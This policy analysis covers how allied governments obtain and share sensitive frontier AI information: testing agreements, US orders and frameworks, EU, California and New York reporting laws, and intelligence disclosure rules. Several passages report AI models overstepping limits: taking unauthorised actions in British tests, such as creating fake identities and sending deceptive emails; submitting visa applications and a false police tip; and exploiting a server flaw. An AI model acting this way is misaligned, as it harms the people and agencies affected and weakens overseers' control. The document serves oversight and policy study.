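# Sharing sensitive frontier AI information among allies, for crisis response and accountability

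## What the information is, who holds it and why allies want it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. A few companies, most of them American, build these models, and much of the important information about them stays private, including early test results and details of attempted thefts. Private information like this is sensitive if its spread could cause harm, expose a source or damage a company, whether or not it is formally classified. Allied governments share some of it in confidence to contain emergencies that AI systems cause or make worse, and to establish afterwards who was responsible and hold them accountable. Spy and cybersecurity agencies have exchanged secrets for decades, but private companies are usually the first to hold secrets about frontier AI.

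A case from April 2026 shows the difficulty. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so capable at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. About 50 industry partners got access instead, to harden their defences, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Anthropic said it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defence, Euronews (2026) reported. US agencies called the heads of the country's most important banks to a crisis meeting, by the account in heise online's *Anthropic: AI security model only for the USA?*

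Most European governments learned far less. Of eight European cybersecurity agencies that Politico asked, only Germany's BSI had any contact with Anthropic, and it had talked with the company but had no access to the model, Mythos. Gizmodo quoted a spokesperson for the Dutch agency as saying that the real impact was "difficult to verify without technical details". Mythos could find and exploit hidden flaws in the software that runs banks, power grids and governments, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times article that appeared under that title in the Miami Herald. Dutch hospitals and grid operators use much of the same software as American ones. The Dutch agency therefore knew that the country was probably exposed, but had little way to tell where or how badly.

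The missing details mattered because an agency that cannot tell which systems are at risk cannot decide which to isolate first. Anthropic's partners were working on repairs that customers in every country could install, but repairs take time and some old equipment never gets them. Time was also short, because Anthropic expected other developers to release models with similar abilities in about 18 months.

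Britain was the exception, as its AI Security Institute tested Mythos and confirmed that the model could carry out complex attacks that no earlier model had completed. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had acted on the findings. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing a successor, Mythos 5, only in September. Techzine added that ENISA did not have the newer Mythos 5.1 and that, according to an insider, neither did the British institute. Access to one model becomes outdated within months, so allies want a standing arrangement for access to new models.

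### Institutes, alliances and classified documents

An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Some countries call theirs a safety institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These bodies depend heavily on what companies agree to show them. By October 2024, the US institute had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and institutes in several countries had agreements with each other. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the aims of those agreements ranged from exchanging test methods to passing on information from companies, including access to models.

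Intelligence alliances are older and more secretive than networks of institutes. Their members' spy agencies routinely share secret information under common rules about who may read it. The best known is the Five Eyes, made up of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members' cyber agencies jointly warned in June 2026 that advanced AI hacking tools were months away from wide availability, CyberScoop reported. Membership differs between the two kinds of network. Japan has signed agreements between institutes but is outside the Five Eyes. Germany and the Netherlands are also outside the Five Eyes, although both are military allies of the United States.

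Officials classify a document when they judge that its disclosure would damage national security. They mark it with a level, such as Secret or Top Secret, which determines what vetting a reader needs and which computers may hold the document. Readers must also need it for their work. A company's own test report ordinarily isn't classified. If an intelligence agency writes the same finding into a secret report, the government must treat its copy as classified, while the finding remains a trade secret at the company. The person best placed to act on the finding may then be an engineer at an allied power company who has no right to read it.

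### Seven kinds of sensitive information

The table sorts the information by who usually has it, what an ally could do with it and what harm a leak would cause. "Weights" are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

| Kind | Usual holders | Use to an ally | Harm from a leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability test results | Developer, AI security institutes, outside testers | Work out which national systems are exposed and prepare before release | Attackers and rival developers learn what is possible and where to look |
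| Model weights and training methods | Developer | Test the model in depth | A thief can run or adapt the model without its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Developer, outside researchers, institutes | Check models in use at home and watch for misuse | Misusers get a working method until the developer closes the gap |
| Security breaches | Developer, its suppliers, investigators | Search its own networks for the same intruder | The intruder learns what defenders have noticed |
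| Incidents of harm or near-harm | Developer, users, victims, the authority that took the report | Recognise the same failure early and contain it | Victims lose privacy; the company faces lawsuits and lost trust |
| Planned releases | Developer, sometimes its home government | Schedule repairs and extra staff before the date | Competitors and investors gain an unfair advantage; attackers can plan |
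| Intelligence on foreign programmes and attackers | Intelligence agencies, company security teams | Adjust defences and help to identify an attacker | A source falls silent or comes to harm |

The information in the first six rows originates mainly inside companies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes critical information about frontier capabilities as "siloed in private companies", and contrasts this with earlier technologies that the US government had funded and helped to develop. Allied governments have less direct access than the US government, since they often have no domestic developer to ask.

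Test results are the hardest kind of information to handle, because just knowing that a result exists can help a rival. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials feared China might steal the work and build on it. CSET accepts that a government may want to keep rivals uncertain about frontier capabilities for a while, to give policymakers time to prepare, but it also sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive results, since too much secrecy would breed mistrust between countries.

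The risks of sharing model weights clearly outweigh the benefits. CSET considers the leading American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could quickly adapt stolen weights to its own ends. Allies seldom need the weights, because their testers can learn most of what they want by using the model through a controlled connection. Allies do, however, have a good claim to early notice of breaches. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised users had gained access to a version of Mythos. Anthropic held the records, and every government whose networks such users might attack had an interest in what the investigation found.

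Intelligence on foreign programmes comes first from governments. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. Its *News & Highlights* (2026) records that in September 2026 it joined two other agencies in publicly warning that China-based companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distilling means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies can see suspicious use of their own models, while intelligence agencies may know who is behind it, so neither can easily establish both facts alone. Some tests also need both companies and government. For example, CAISI and US national laboratories use classified data to measure what models know about chemical and biological weapons.

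Each additional holder of the information is another place it can leak from. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends treating the sharing system as a high-value asset, because a breach could increase overall risk. Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) also warns of a slower danger, damage to an institute's relations with companies. A developer whose test results are shared more widely than it expected may give the institute less information next time.

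### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry association whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary. Companies, researchers and governments exchange findings with one another before anything has gone wrong. This depends on trust, because participants hold back if they expect a fine, a lawsuit or a lost advantage. Incident reporting begins when an event meets a set definition. The report normally goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a deadline and often under a legal duty. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it in real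 time. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams usually lead, and government agencies join in serious cases.

The Forum's practical advice follows from these differences. If joining a sharing group can trigger a duty to report, companies will say less in the group. If companies must report a cause before investigators have found it, early reports will be unreliable. A law that requires reports does not create a team able to act on them. The Forum also wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, so that serious reports are not lost among minor ones. This last point calls for some caution because the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, though an excess of minor reports is a real problem.

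The Forum's scheme shows how limited voluntary sharing can be. Under a March 2025 agreement, members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. Even then, a report to one government would not reach its allies until someone decided to pass it on.

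The cryptography findings do not fit neatly into any one of the three. The companies went to the government before any known attack, which resembles sharing. Agencies then urged operators to replace vulnerable systems, which looked like a response.

### From discovery to consequences

Six steps lead from a discovery inside a company to a penalty for whoever misuses it: governments obtain the information, release it, transmit it, respond, attribute the misuse and impose consequences. "Release" here means a government's decision to let an ally have the information, not the sale of a model. The cryptography case went through the first four steps.

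The US government obtained the information first and took longer to decide on its release. In private conversations since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, VandeHei reported. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In accompanying guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them.

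Britain was told more about the discovery than the public was, but an ally that holds a secret may lack the authority to explain it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. Questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

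The responses differed. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems move by the end of 2030, while Whitehouse insisted that the dates were not optional. Germany's BSI called for stronger encryption, as reported in Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026). The steps can also overlap. By VandeHei's account, the US administration had asked the companies to pause this line of work before the public heard anything.

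Attribution, which means judging who is responsible for an act, would begin only if somebody exploited the weaknesses. Consequences could then range from a diplomatic protest to sanctions or a prosecution. These last steps require more evidence than the earlier ones. A warning that names no algorithm can persuade a network operator to replace old encryption sooner, but a minister about to accuse another state needs evidence that the ministry's own experts can examine, and a prosecutor needs evidence that a court can hear.

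## How governments learn what companies and rival states are doing

A government can share only what it has learned, and even the US government gets much of its information about frontier AI from companies that choose to provide it. Officials also test models, receive companies' incident reports and spy on foreign programmes, and companies have their own arrangement for warning one another. An ally that depends on any of these sources needs to know how quickly the information reaches an official and whether that official may send it abroad.

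### Testing agreements

Testing gives officials the most detail. CAISI, the American institute, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. All five developers now let CAISI test their models before release and study them afterwards.

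The developer supplies the model itself, often with its safeguards weakened or removed. Testers want such versions because when a model refuses a dangerous request, they cannot tell whether it could have complied. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. American defence and intelligence officials can therefore learn of a result while the model is still secret.

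Allies have much less to rely on. The announcement refers to information-sharing in general terms but names no foreign recipient and sets no deadline for passing on a result. An ally that wants a result has to ask CAISI, which has good reason to ask the developer first because the agreements are voluntary.

Britain can learn some things about American models by testing them itself. In July 2026 its AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity evaluations in which two American models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the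 count is a poor guide to how they behave in ordinary use. But the tests let British officials see the behaviour first-hand, without waiting for an American agency to describe it.

### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a second route for information to reach the US government. The NSA and other agencies first develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and a developer may ask for a ruling on a model still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together to help protect critical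 infrastructure. Every stage is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing scheme.

The length of the government's window was in dispute. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

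For an ally, who gets access first matters more than how long the window lasts. The 30 days are for the US government, and a foreign agency that became a trusted partner would start work only after they ended, at the same time as private companies. It might not learn much from American officials in the meantime, because the order makes the government's access subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements". Depending on how the parties draft those requirements, an official who finds something alarming may need the developer's consent before warning another country.

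The framework that fills in these details is not public. The White House went through it with selected companies on 4 August, and only companies that take part will receive a copy. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that allies outside the process would be "left guessing", and it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. Sources described some of the contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source (its developer does not let others download it), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access.

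Two of the reported choices limit what the government will learn. Officials asked companies for models as close to launch-ready as possible, Nolan reported, so the review does not cover the months when a company's own staff may already be using the model. The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. That exempts the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer for an American review.

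People with opposing views on AI regulation criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to run it openly. Hiding the test questions is defensible, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them and escape the designation. That reasoning does not apply to the list of trusted partners, which is what an allied government most needs to see.

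### The October reporting demand and the September Accord

Until October 2026, the federal government had made no general demand that AI companies report incidents. It made one after Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and found no breach of its systems, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder.

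The next day Anthropic briefed the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). The task force's leaders replied publicly to the whole industry that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement, and that this was "not optional". Their statement cited no statute and named no penalty. It also didn't define "incident", so companies have to guess whether a harmless malfunction counts.

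Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on the same day. It described models that had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a foreign ministry with a similar visa website could read the whole account without learning whether to check its own records.

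The first application was submitted in May. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the government in the second week of October. A rule requiring immediate reporting would have saved perhaps two weeks. Only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened the four months before the discovery.

The White House had already asked for better monitoring, among other things. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers: a company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. According to *Trump's AI "constitution"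 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

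The Accord is a weaker source of information for governments than it looks. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers sends findings to American or foreign officials. A government would therefore learn of a failed audit only if the company volunteered it or someone asked the right question. The Accord may still improve the information governments receive, because a company with working monitors notices its incidents sooner and can describe them more accurately.

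The task force might offer a route to allies. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, whose office also coordinates American intelligence relationships with foreign services, so a report that reaches him is close to people who talk to allies every day. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, and commissioned a report on risks that include "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The period ends in mid-February 2027 and could produce permanent reporting rules.

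### Reporting duties in law

The European Union, California and New York have gone further and written reporting duties into law. The EU's AI Act sets the basic duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and a code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law, and it applies from January 2027.

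| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Close to California's, after amendment |
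| Deadline | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable law enforcement or public safety agency | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
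| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and security-sensitive information | Reports are exempt from public-records requests; the state publishes anonymised yearly summaries | Broadly as in California |
| Foreign governments | Officials may exchange confidential information with regulators abroad, if a confidentiality arrangement is in place | No provision; the state may send reports to the federal government | No express provision |

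The reporting rules differ most on theft. If a spy copied a model's weights and nobody was physically harmed, the European code would require a report within five days, while SB 53 would not require one at all. For an ally, the theft itself is an emergency, and a warning that came only after someone was injured would have lost most of its use.

California also sets a high threshold for harm. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's visa applications fell far short of that, and they probably would not have counted as a serious incident in Europe either. The event that led Washington to demand immediate reports from the whole industry would probably not have required a report under any of these laws. A lower threshold would catch more such early signs, but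 it would also bring the large number of minor reports that the Frontier Model Forum has warned about.

Only the EU AI Act provides for sharing with governments outside the bloc, and only once the EU or a member state has concluded a confidentiality arrangement with the country receiving the information. Inside the bloc, the Act already works as a form of allied sharing, because one report to the AI Office can benefit 27 countries. A report made in California can reach another country only after two decisions, neither of which has a deadline. State officials must first decide to send it to the federal government, after weighing trade secrets, public safety, the developer's own security and national security, and a federal official must then decide to send it abroad.

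The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, though the company would still want to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general.

Employees are another source, and sometimes a faster one. Basu noted a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. SB 53 protects employees who work on assessing and managing safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Such a warning can reach officials before any incident occurs. But one employee rarely sees all the evidence, so the warning may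 be incomplete or mistaken, and officials would need to check it with the company before alarming an ally.

### Sharing between companies

Developers warn one another mainly under the March 2025 agreement set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, such as attempts to corrupt training data; threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to access or tamper with a model; and capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to act autonomously.

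Companies have stronger reasons to share information about threats and vulnerabilities than about capabilities. An attacker who targets one developer will probably try the others, so a developer gives up little by warning them and may get a useful warning in return. It gains much less by telling rivals that its unreleased model has crossed a dangerous threshold, because doing so also reveals how far ahead it is. The exchange therefore probably works less well for capabilities, which governments find hardest to learn about by other means.

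The Forum's membership is a further limit. In May 2026 it included no Chinese developers, and it did not include xAI, which has signed the White House Accord and a testing agreement with CAISI. The Forum's founding mandate also extends to civil society and government, but so far the Forum's agreement binds only member companies.

### Proposals for one place to send reports

A developer with alarming news in late 2026 could report it to CAISI, the NSA, the White House task force, a state emergency office or the EU's AI Office. None of them has a duty to tell all the others. Several proposals would create a single recipient to sort reports and forward them to people who can act.

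The most developed early design came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Its paper *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues, borrowed from the way software researchers report security flaws. When a "finder", such as a developer or an outside tester, discovered that a model could do something with serious potential for misuse, they would report it to a government-backed coordinator. The coordinator would check the evidence and pass the important cases to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability spread. The design was for US agencies, so an ally would have depended on one of them to forward the warning.

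The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Such centres already exist for banks, hospitals, power companies and other industries. Members report signs of an attack, and analysts remove identifying details and circulate a warning. This works well for threats to AI systems and attacks that use AI, where many organisations face the same intruder. A centre with hundreds of members cannot keep secret capability results confidential for long, so it is poorly suited to sharing them.

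The order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form something narrower, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, working with the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure collaborate voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms the ones that people or models find, and decides which to repair first. Allies benefit indirectly from the repairs, but they may not hear of a flaw until its repair is released. The clearinghouse has no role when the problem is a model's behaviour or its knowledge of biology.

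Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued that the urgent gap in information sharing is in biology. Rebecca Hersman formerly led the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. Cyberattacks are common, so governments and companies have years of practice sharing information about them. Attempts to misuse biology are rare, and no comparable channel exists for them. Evidence about who is trying to obtain biological weapons is mostly classified, so developers' safety teams cannot read it. A company may therefore know that its model could help with a pathogen without knowing what a real attacker would ask, while an intelligence agency may know what attackers are seeking without knowing whether the model could help them.

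Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre. Fusion centres seat analysts from different organisations together so that they can combine what they know. This one would combine government threat intelligence with the companies' knowledge of their models. The case for it rests partly on a security dispute in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 18 days. Hersman called the handling of the dispute a "pickup game", in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went and had no agreed set of facts. Other groups have reached similar conclusions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has called for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", the Center for a New American Security wants more sharing with the AI industry, and CSET has argued for giving developers national-security intelligence.

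A fusion centre would probably improve the quality of information, since a report is more useful once someone who knows the threat has read it. But it could make sharing with allies harder by putting more company findings into classified documents. The centre would have to keep those findings separate from the start to send them abroad quickly. Governments would still depend on companies under all of these proposals. Hersman herself described trust between the two sides as "running low" after June, and a voluntary centre would receive less information as trust fell.

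### Reports before and during training

Most of these channels give governments information late. The August framework covers launch-ready models, and the incident laws generally apply only after harm has occurred. Some governments have also sought earlier notice, during or before training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests found. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU still requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's threshold of computing power, or of learning that it will. California asks large developers for a related report, normally every three months, summarizing the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models.

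The main argument for early reports is that models can do harm, or reveal something dangerous, well before release. The visa applications came from a model in testing, an unreleased model was involved in the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026 were also found through unreleased models. Weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends, and sometimes before. An allied government would need months to replace equipment in hospitals or power stations, so a 30-day window before launch is of little use to it.

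If AI systems do a growing share of building their successors, a model's abilities could rise sharply between scheduled reports. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures would give officials some warning that the next model might arrive early.

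The companies' objections have some merit. Tests on a half-trained model can mislead in either direction, since abilities may appear late and further training changes how a model behaves. Training plans are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Delay hurts developers in a market where competitors release models weeks apart, which helps explain why some in the industry wanted the government's window cut to 14 days. Developers also worry that a duty to notify the government will become a duty to ask its permission. Computing power is also an imperfect trigger for notification, because better methods let later models reach the same ability with less of it.

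These objections are strong against compulsory government testing of every intermediate version, but weaker against requiring a company to send a short notice when it begins a large training run or when its own tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Such a notice reveals little about method and delays nothing, and the European rule shows that a government can require notice without also requiring companies to get its approval. The threshold notice would be more useful to allies, because a foreign agency could use it to decide which systems to start protecting, but could do almost nothing with the news that a training run had begun.

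### Intelligence on foreign programmes

Reporting laws in Europe and America do not cover a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in those markets. The easiest way for governments to learn about such a laboratory's work is to test the models it releases. CAISI has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as Axios noted. DeepSeek lets anyone download its weights, so a British or Japanese institute can repeat the tests on its own computers without asking permission or exposing a source. Results like these are the easiest to share among allies. But they cover only what the developer has chosen to release, and they arrive after everyone, including criminals, already has access to the model.

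Unreleased models are much harder to assess. Analysts can roughly estimate a programme's computing power from chip shipments, procurement notices, job advertisements, research papers and satellite photographs of data centres, but they cannot tell from these what the computers are running. The estimate is harder to make when a developer rents machines in a third country or spreads its work over many sites. A better training method may leave no physical trace. It can fit in a short document that a few dozen people have read, so finding out about it takes an intercepted message or a human source.

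AI companies can tell the agencies about distillation and other suspicious use of their models, but the agencies share information poorly with the companies. Hersman expected that knowledge of how hostile groups pursue dangerous capabilities would stay "locked behind highly classified walls". A developer's monitoring team cannot search its logs for a method unless someone has described it to them.

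Spying also cannot make up for weak reporting at home. American law bars the NSA from targeting American citizens and companies without a court order, so the agency may know a good deal about a laboratory in Beijing but depend on a voluntary briefing to learn about one in San Francisco. An ally could in theory spy on an American developer, but if the operation were discovered, it would endanger the cooperation it was meant to supplement.

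Estimates of foreign programmes can also be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful. Analysts could count missiles on launch pads from photographs, but an estimate of a rival's unreleased model may rest on one intercepted conversation or one informant. An ally that wants to check such an estimate will have to ask for the details that the collecting agency most wants to protect.

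## How a government decides what to release, and in what form

Whether an ally gets those details depends on choices that begin when an analyst writes the report. In a hypothetical case, the NSA intercepts messages in which a hacking group boasts of an AI model that can break into a common make of power-station controller. An American developer has already told officials, in confidence, that its own unreleased model can do the same. An analyst puts both in a Secret report. Dutch power companies use these controllers, and an American liaison officer in The Hague wants to warn them.

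The United States' rules matter most to allies because so many of the secrets originate there. Much of the text of these rules is public. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, issued the central directive in March 2013 and published it in October 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' article *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015). The rules therefore predate frontier AI.

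### From secret report to usable warning

Under ODNI's *ICD 710*, the directive on markings, the analyst who originates the report is responsible for deciding how secret it is and, separately, who may receive it. The analyst must choose the lowest classification level and the lightest sharing restrictions that are sufficient.

Whether the Dutch can see the report depends more on the restrictions marked on it than on its classification level. If the analyst marks it as releasable to named countries, anyone authorised to hold it may give it to those countries. If the analyst adds no restriction, a trained disclosure officer at any agency that receives the report may release it, under ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*. If the analyst marks it NOFORN, short for "no foreign nationals", nobody may show it to a foreigner, however well vetted, until the originating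 agency agrees.

*U.S. Intelligence Sharing* (Byman, 2025) concludes that analysts mark information NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) far too often, essentially by default. Daniel Byman, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, based this on more than 35 interviews with current and former officials and experts. Officers risk punishment and, rarely, prosecution for releasing too much, but no penalty for withholding too much. One foreign official told Byman that information from the official's own service had later turned up marked NOFORN. The interviews were off the record and concentrated on problems, so they cannot show how often this happens. Most of those interviewed also valued what the United States shared.

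The analyst may also add the marking ORCON, for originator control. Anyone who receives the report can circulate it within their own organisation but needs the originator's permission to send it further. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* lists cybersecurity vulnerability assessments among the material that may carry the marking, so a report about weak controllers could qualify. Unclassified information, such as the developer's own test report, cannot carry it.

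Originator control also applies when a report is shared abroad. Under ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, officials should normally be confident that a foreign recipient will protect the report about as well as the United States would, and will not pass it on or use it for a new purpose without the originating agency's approval. The United States accepts the same limit on reports it receives. If the intercept in the example had come from a British agency, the NSA would need British consent before telling the Dutch.

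The liaison officer's request goes to a disclosure officer at the NSA, who must find an identifiable benefit to the United States, such as supporting an alliance or getting useful information in return. The disclosure officer can then allow "disclosure", where Dutch officials read the report but keep no copy, or "release", where they keep one. The disclosure officer must give written reasons for a refusal. The liaison officer may respond by proposing different wording, and the director of national intelligence settles disputes that the agencies cannot resolve.

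Some contents need more than this officer's consent. Non-public intelligence about a "US person" may go abroad only where an executive order and its procedures allow it. The order counts American corporations as US persons, so the developer's name would probably have to be removed. A passage on weaknesses in Dutch networks might need the director's approval, because officials ordinarily do not give a country intelligence about itself. Certain nuclear weapons data fall outside these rules and can go only to governments that have a formal nuclear cooperation agreement. This restriction could affect tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

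The liaison officer might do better to ask for a tear-line, a version of the report without its sources and methods. The full report might quote the messages, name the group and cite the developer's test. The tear-line might state only that a capable group probably has an AI tool that works against this make of controller, and that operators should take the controllers off the internet. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires the short version to stay consistent with the facts and judgements of the original, so the NSA could not change "probably" to "certainly". A Dutch engineer can act on such a warning, but a Dutch analyst who doubts it cannot check it, because the NSA has removed the evidence.

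Originator-controlled reports about threats must normally include a tear-line from the start. But finished reports that draw on all kinds of sources are exempt, and a report combining an intercept with a company's test could well fall under that exemption. It would then get a tear-line only if somebody asked for it.

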